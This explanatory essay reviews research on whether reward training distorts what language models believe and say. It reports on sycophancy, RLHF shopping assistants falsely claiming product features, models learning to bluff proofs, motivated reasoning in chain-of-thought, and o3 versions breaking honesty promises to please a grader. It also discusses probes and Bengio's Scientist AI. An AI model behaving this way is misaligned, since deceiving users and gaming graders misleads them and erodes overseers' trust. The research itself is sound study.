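Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). When a user doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training for human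 approval can therefore encourage sycophancy, although optimising answers for a model of those preferences increased some forms of it and reduced others.

One test distinguished what the assistants knew from what they said. They could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem, but if a user attributed it to Sylvia Plath, they often discussed it as hers without correcting the mistake.

Later work examined activity inside the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) traced sycophantic answers to the late layers by copying activity between runs with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy was much easier to detect from internal activity than from the text. In a Falcon model, however, sycophancy may lie mostly in the choice of words.

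### How to measure what a model believes

The simplest way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability it gives each answer. But reward training directly changes these probabilities, and they can depend on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for "Was Tom pleased?" and 50% for "Did Tom enjoy it?", it isn't clear that either number is its belief.

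A probe avoids the model's answers. Researchers record the network's activity while it processes statements they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + c

where h is the list of activations, w is a learned direction and c sets the cutoff. A positive score counts as "true".

A probe meant to detect truth can instead detect something that correlates with it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe trained on a number-comparison task in which the rule was always "greater". The probe scored perfectly, but when the rule was flipped, its score fell to exactly zero at some layers. It had learned to read the sizes of the numbers, which had always matched the right answer during training. A new probe trained under the flipped rule scored perfectly, so the model's activations still encoded the right answer.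 *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that failed on negated sentences, and finds that probes transfer worse to problems that take several steps.

Reward training can also change the direction that a probe reads. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the direction separating reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. The average cosine between the two was about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A probe trained before reinforcement learning may therefore misread the model afterwards. Retraining the probe solves this problem, but it shows only that the network contains the information, not that the model uses it.

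Researchers can also check whether one belief explains many answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 questions and decisions to each model about every case, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision,

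log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b describe how the model responds to that question. They then estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. The probabilities that capable models stated outright were fairly good measures of z.

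A model's answers can be consistent without being sincere. If reward had taught a model to give the flattering answer to all 16 questions, a single value of z would explain its answers very well.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared belief with assertion in small Llama models that acted as shopping assistants. A user wanted a product with a certain feature. The information given to the model showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or didn't mention the feature. The paper tested the models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

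| What the model's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief by the probability it gave each answer to a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when claims don't depend on beliefs. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model is less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it".

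That is plausible, but the index alone can't establish it, because the correlation would also fall if claims stayed the same and beliefs became random. The measure of belief is also itself an answer from the reward-trained network.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles that list some facts and rules and ask whether a further fact follows. The model could prove that it does, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that follows. A checker verified the proofs and lists. A correct list earned a reward of r, but the model also earned b if it claimed that the fact follows but gave no valid proof, which made bluffing possible. Before reward training, 77% of the model's lists were correct, so an honest attempt at a puzzle where the fact doesn't follow earned 0.77r on average. When b was well above 0.77r, the model learned to bluff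 on nearly all such puzzles. This didn't happen in any run where honest attempts initially earned more than bluffing.

The researchers trained a probe before the reward training began, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one puzzle where the fact follows and one where it doesn't, the probe still scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores for puzzles where the fact doesn't follow had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them, much as the models' own answers did.

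Suppose that before training, puzzles where the fact doesn't follow score about −2 and the rest about +2. If training moves these scores to +1 and +3, the order is intact, but every score is now positive, so every puzzle counts as "follows". Bottman and Oblomkov take the intact order to mean that the model still represents the truth but has stopped reporting it. The shift could also mean that reward made the model more inclined to believe that every fact follows, just as someone can overestimate how much all her friends like her and still rank them correctly. The probe might also be picking up the answer the model is about to give. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to test whether a bluffing model relies on its claim when later reasoning depends on it.

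The evidence is clearer when the model isn't rewarded for stating falsehoods. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested statements about cities, inventors and other simple facts. A probe trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B used the finished assistant's activity to classify statements as true or false with 81% to 99% accuracy, never more than 2.3 points worse than a probe trained on the assistant itself. Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's activity also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the assistant's own direction did, so the direction affects its answers. By contrast, developers do reward assistants for refusing harmful requests, and the direction that governs those refusals had changed a great deal.

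Later training can alter how a model represents the truth of a statement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures with false beliefs, such as Darwin's belief that an aether carries light. They measured how far false statements moved in the model's representation of truth, on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Training on examples of a character's speech moved the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave broadly. This moved false statements that excused or denied historical atrocities by 0.28. The misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from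 them 82% of the time, which is much more like a change in belief than a change in manner of speaking. But the training was imitation, not reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that reward has the same effect.

### Reasoning toward a trained answer

Reward can also distort the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. For example, they trained it to recommend a small immediate payment over a larger later one, then told it to favour the later one. As training went on, the model followed the principles less, and its reasoning increasingly misinterpreted or downplayed them to justify the rewarded answers. A model trained to choose safe options and another trained to choose risky ones each produced arguments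 for the choices it was trained to make. One model trained to comply with harmful requests wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

Another language model scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its scores were within one point of a researcher's on 46 of the 50 examples they both scored. In most of the tests, the researchers asked the model being tested for the correct answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend an answer it has already given. Without that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased during training, but less smoothly.

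This resembles Byrnes's man with the coconut, who holds the ending fixed and looks for a way to reach it. A model's conclusion can also be fixed before it writes the argument. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would rationalise the hinted answer, and did so as well as another language model that read the complete reasoning. The bias in these tests came from the prompt, and a base model could learn one-sided argument from human writing by prediction alone. The evidence that suggests a role for reward is the increase during Howe and Carroll's training.

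A model's stated reasons can also become more accurate without better describing what the network does. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a model's stated reason matched the correct one from 0.38 to as much as 0.47 (*Why2Speak*, 2026). *Why2Speak* warns that this doesn't show that the model acted on the stated reason, and that a probe applied after the reasoning may only recover the explanation the model has just written.

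### Which beliefs a model acts on

Reward may change which beliefs affect a model's behavior without changing the beliefs themselves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version to predict thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

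The researchers then put the models in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one.

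Tests of coding style make it less likely that the late version had simply learned more from the documents. In these tests, the documents said that the grader's preferences on matters such as single or double quotation marks conflicted with those of users or leadership, or with an invented European law. As the run progressed, models increasingly sided with the grader. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, behaviour changed comparatively little. If the late version were just better at learning from documents, it should have responded more strongly in these cases too.

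The researchers always described two conflicting authorities because describing only one had misled them. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favours a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that changes its behaviour after learning about the grader could likewise be acting on a guess about what users want.

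Reward may also make a network represent some things more clearly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easier to cheat on from those that are harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. This knowledge is accurate and helps the model earn reward. Mira's model would similarly learn to represent Tom's frown more precisely than his shirt.

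### What a separate world model would change

Keeping the world model separate would not make an agent truthful. An agent whose world model correctly showed that a product lacked a feature could still claim that the product had it, if another part of the agent were trained on customer satisfaction. The agent could also argue for whatever conclusion reward favoured, or act on its beliefs about the grader and ignore its beliefs about its developers. The fact that language models bluff is therefore not evidence against Byrnes's argument, which is about what an agent believes.

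The fact that language models still represented the truth internally also doesn't show that separation is unnecessary. In these experiments, the reward depended on what the model wrote, so a model could earn it by changing its output without changing what it believed. Mira can't earn Approval Reward just by announcing that Tom loved the soup, so her belief is under a pressure that the beliefs of the shopping assistants and puzzle solvers were not.

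A closer comparison to Ned's case would be a language model rewarded for what a probe detects inside it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2026 study in which Fel and colleagues used a probe's score in training. The probe stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through it. A gradient through the probe would specify how to change the network's activity to raise the score. The deity's rule altered Ned's vision in the same way. Without that gradient, training can only reinforce outputs that happened to come with high scores.

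To measure the effect of separating prediction from reward, researchers could train two copies of a language model, rewarding each copy when a probe indicates that it believes a pleasant falsehood. The reward would change every weight in the first copy but only the part that chooses what to write in the second, whose predictive network would stay frozen. If only the first copy later reasoned from the falsehood in situations where believing it brought no reward, the separation would have protected the second copy's beliefs.

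## Whether the leaks can be closed without losing competence

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes accepts that an agent whose desires have no effect on its beliefs is possible, but he doubts it could be highly competent. He expects it to be crippled in some way, for example by learning slowly or needing far more data. Asked whether future AI will have biases like ours, he answers "yes, but maybe it doesn't matter too much".

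### Byrnes's dilemma

His argument has four steps.

1. Either an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to improve its own thinking and pick out informative things to learn from, or it can't.
2. If it can, its desires help to decide what it observes and thinks about, so it will be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning.
3. If it can't, it is unlikely ever to do innovative science as well as people do. Byrnes's examples are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through all programs up to a certain length and running time.
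4. So any AI that does such science will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning.

Byrnes calls this "pretty watertight", but step 2 has a gap, because desires that control what an agent learns need not favour pleasant conclusions. If Mira chose whom to question purely by how much she would learn, a desire would still select her data, but she wouldn't go to the choir for compliments. Step 3 is Byrnes's 2023 guess about technology.

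AI systems now do innovative science, and some of it doesn't depend on an agent directing its own learning. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes methods in mathematics and program search that generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions. These methods have improved results on problems open for decades. A program that proposes candidates doesn't need to choose well what to learn next if a checker can reject its mistakes with very little time and computation.

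Byrnes's guess holds up better where tests are expensive. Zitnik notes that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, so a laboratory that can run twenty experiments a year has to choose them well. Some AI systems already propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and use the results to begin the cycle again. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes these as "early shoots". Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik says the evidence for the full cycle is still often anecdotal.

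Since GPT-4, developers have started rewarding language models for solving problems through long reasoning, so the models now direct much of their own thinking within a task, though they rarely choose their own training data. They have become more competent, and Howe and Carroll found that reward can teach them to use such reasoning to defend a favoured answer. Both changes are roughly what Byrnes would predict, although these models don't fit neatly on either side of his dilemma.

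### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, proposes to avoid the problem by building a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his design, which he calls Scientist AI. One component proposes theories about what caused the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

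*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and nothing that happens after people read its answers can count for or against it. If an answer changes the world, records of the change may go into the data for a later model. A model rewarded for making Mira happy would learn to tell her that Tom loved the soup, whether or not he did, whereas this predictor would gain nothing by pleasing her.

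The design also separates facts from claims. If Tom says the soup was lovely, the data record only that he said it. The predictor must treat "Tom liked the soup" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as politeness. This is meant to help where ordinary predictive learning can fail, as with Tom's polite smiles. But the predictor seldom sees confirmed answers outside science and mathematics, and Bengio and colleagues assume, but have not shown, that it will still learn to infer such hidden facts well there.

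Their main theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even with a filter blocking risky answers. It states that

probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar prediction error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. Nobody can yet calculate either number. The theorem also does little to rule out ordinary bias, since a predictor's estimates could all be slightly too optimistic without making it dangerous in this sense.

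Scientist AI was still under construction in November 2026. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, nobody has shown that such a system can match the best agents at research.

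### How it would choose experiments

A scientist has to decide what to investigate, which seems to need a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes to choose experiments by expected information gain, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. For an experiment with two possible results,

information gain = H(overall chance) − average of H(chance under each theory)

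where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose Mira thinks it equally likely that Tom winced because he dislikes cumin and because he had toothache. She could serve the soup again without cumin. He will smile with probability 0.9 if he dislikes cumin and 0.1 if his tooth hurts. The overall probability of a smile is 0.5, so she can expect to gain 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about why he winced. Or she could ask whether the soup was all right. He would politely say yes with probability 0.9 if he dislikes cumin and 0.95 if he doesn't, so she can expect to gain less than 0.01 bits. Serving the new soup is therefore the better experiment, whichever answer she hopes for.

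To estimate such gains with little compute, the system would generate a possible experiment, pick a theory in proportion to its probability, and simulate a result as if the theory were true. A network trained on many of these simulations would learn to estimate the gain directly. A second network would learn to propose experiments, choosing informative ones more often without always choosing the one with the highest estimated gain. People would carry out the experiments after a safety check.

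This answers step 2 of Byrnes's dilemma fairly well. Something like a desire controls what the system learns, but it is a desire for information and favours no particular answer. But the paper warns that a system seeking information might tamper with its sources, and proposes to exclude such plans from consideration. It also warns that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

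Bengio and colleagues therefore put the power to act in separate code that people can inspect. Any learned part that chooses searches or tools should count as successful only if it improves the predictor's fit to its fixed data. They concede that training the predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

Information gain also doesn't measure which questions matter. One bit about Tom's shoelaces counts as much as one bit about a cancer drug, so someone has to choose the subject. A company could ask only about its drug's benefits and never about its side effects. The predictor's answers would all be accurate, but they would cover only what the company wanted to ask about. Demski had the same worry about separating an agent's wants from its predictions.

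### Rewards for finding things out

An agent with goals could borrow part of this approach. Suppose Mira has a letter from the tax office and thinks there is a 60% chance of bad news, worth −5 to her, and a 40% chance of good news, worth 2. Opening it is worth −2.2 on average, so she leaves it closed. If she got a separate reward of 3 for learning any important fact, good or bad, opening it would be worth 0.8 on average. The extra reward would stop her from avoiding evidence just because it might be unwelcome. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar when it rewards a visual area for noticing a lion.

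The difficulty is deciding what counts as important. If the reward depends on Mira's own beliefs about importance, she can earn it by believing that she has discovered something important, and she may start to see crises in ordinary letters. Rewarding only discoveries that later events confirm would prevent this, but the reward would come late, and some important discoveries would never be confirmed.

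Curiosity rewards are rewards for learning itself. Rewarding reduced uncertainty works better than rewarding surprise, because an agent could collect rewards for surprise forever by tossing a coin, even though it learns nothing from another toss once it knows the coin is fair. An agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty might still spend its time memorising number plates, which are easy to learn and useless.

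If Mira were as sure of her neighbours' disapproval as of the choir's approval, curiosity about the next answer wouldn't lead her to ask her neighbours. The reward has to depend on how much an answer would teach her about each group. After she has asked a hundred choir members, asking one more would teach her almost nothing, while asking her first few neighbours would teach her a lot.

Developers could also reward an AI for doing well in forecasting tournaments. Byrnes likes this as one motive among several. The reward would penalise flattering mistakes about politics or economics that otherwise have no consequences for the agent. However, tournaments can score only questions that get clear answers fairly soon, and a powerful agent might earn the reward by making its forecasts come true.

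### A critic that gains from finding errors

Rewarding an agent for discovery doesn't ensure that it will look for flaws in its own plans. The AI could include a separate critic that is rewarded for finding errors.

But the critic would have a bias of its own. Suppose it earns 1 for each real flaw it reports and loses c for each false alarm. If it thinks a flaw is real with probability p, reporting it is worthwhile when

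p > c/(1 + c)

With no penalty for false alarms, the critic will report every flaw it can think of. With c = 1, it will report only flaws that it thinks are more likely than not, so it may not report a 30% chance of disaster. Asking it for probabilities and scoring their accuracy would avoid having to choose a penalty. Either way, something has to establish which flaws were real, because a critic rewarded for convincing the planner will learn to be convincing whether or not the flaws are real.

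Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in an overview of Scientist AI, describe a "neutral estimator" that judges the ideas a generator proposes. The estimator gains nothing from accepting or rejecting an idea, so it has no incentive to exaggerate flaws, though it may also lack an incentive to look for them.

Running a second system takes time and computing power, and someone has to decide when to use it. Byrnes doubts that programmers could simply give one agent a planning mode and a fault-finding mode. Useful thinking often mixes the two, and the agent still has to decide how to divide its time between them. If its ordinary desires determine that split, it may use the fault-finding mode only on plans it doesn't much care for.

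### Recording how the data were chosen

An agent that records why it saw each piece of evidence can avoid treating a selected sample as a fair one. The labels in Scientist AI's data do part of this by giving the source and date of each claim. For the man with fifty stories about violent socialists, those labels would show which newspaper printed each story, but not that he had searched only for stories about violent socialists.

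Zitnik envisages a more useful record for biomedical research, in which an AI links each result to the hypothesis that produced it. To correct for selection, an agent would also need to know which tests it considered but didn't run, and when it stopped looking. Such records take storage and effort, and the model has to learn how to use them. They also can't replace missing evidence, such as the answers of the neighbours Mira never asked.

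### Habits of self-criticism

Byrnes's remedy is for the agent to learn better habits of thought. The agent can make being wrong less unpleasant, for instance by not building an identity around particular opinions, and can make self-criticism attractive by taking pride in it and spending time with people who admire it.

Byrnes's widget designer shows how this could work. The thought of failure (−5) outweighed the designer's interest in an idea about a weak hinge (+2). If failure becomes less embarrassing (−3) and pride in being careful adds 2, the total is +1 and the designer keeps thinking about the hinge. A little anxiety can also help. Byrnes says that slight worry about publishing an embarrassing mistake probably improves his writing.

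These habits are flexible and can correct both what an agent thinks about and what it chooses to read. But they take time, and pride in being rigorous depends on believing that one is rigorous. A designer can enjoy that feeling after finding three trivial faults and avoiding the serious one.

### Umbrellas and politics

People acquire some of these habits without trying, which is why they rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a man forgot his umbrella and a 30% chance of rain, and that getting soaked is 50 times as bad for him as having to look in his bag. Not checking is then, on average, 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5 times as bad as checking, so checking is worthwhile. Experience can teach him this because the soaking follows soon after the mistake, happens to him, and has an obvious cause.

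Now suppose he wonders whether his party is wrong about taxes. If he doubted the party, he would lose 5 in his friends' respect. Even if the right policy were worth a million to him, a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote would make an accurate opinion worth only 0.1. Since that is less than 5, learning from reward would discourage him from asking the question.

Mira's beliefs about Tom fall in between. She may lose a friend if she misjudges him badly, but politeness hides many of her mistakes, and she may never learn why he stopped coming to dinner. For an AI, a failed proof is like the soaking, because a checker can reject it at once. A mistaken theory of a disease may go uncorrected for years. User ratings can be worse than no correction if they reward the AI for agreeing with people's mistakes.

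### Would a capable agent correct itself?

Byrnes half-jokes that developers should have advanced AIs read *The Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are. He thinks this may not be necessary, because a sufficiently smart AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and would seek out such advice or reinvent it. The AI would still have the same tendencies, but it would learn many habits to compensate for them.

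A good argument for this expectation is that the more an agent can do, the more of its beliefs affect whether it gets what it wants. A voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about taxes, but an AI that set taxes would see its plans fail if it made the same mistake. Greater power would therefore make many political questions more like the umbrella example, where a false belief hurts whoever holds it.

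The main objection is that an agent has to want accurate beliefs before it will work to get them. If Mira wants Tom to enjoy his dinner, she has a reason to find out that he hates cumin. But if she only wants to feel admired, finding out may only spoil the feeling, and greater intelligence would help her avoid finding out. Even an agent that values accuracy in general may flinch from the thought that it is wrong about something it cares about. On Byrnes's account, the brain is most likely to drop a thought when the agent flinches from it.

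In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he couldn't face the possibility of his life's work doing harm. He describes this as motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe", and says the conflict became too much for him when ChatGPT came out. He did correct himself, as Byrnes would expect of a capable thinker who cares about the truth, but only after the technology had arrived. An AI that took as long might already have acted on its mistake. Developers therefore have reason to train and test an agent's willingness to learn unwelcome facts before they give it much power.
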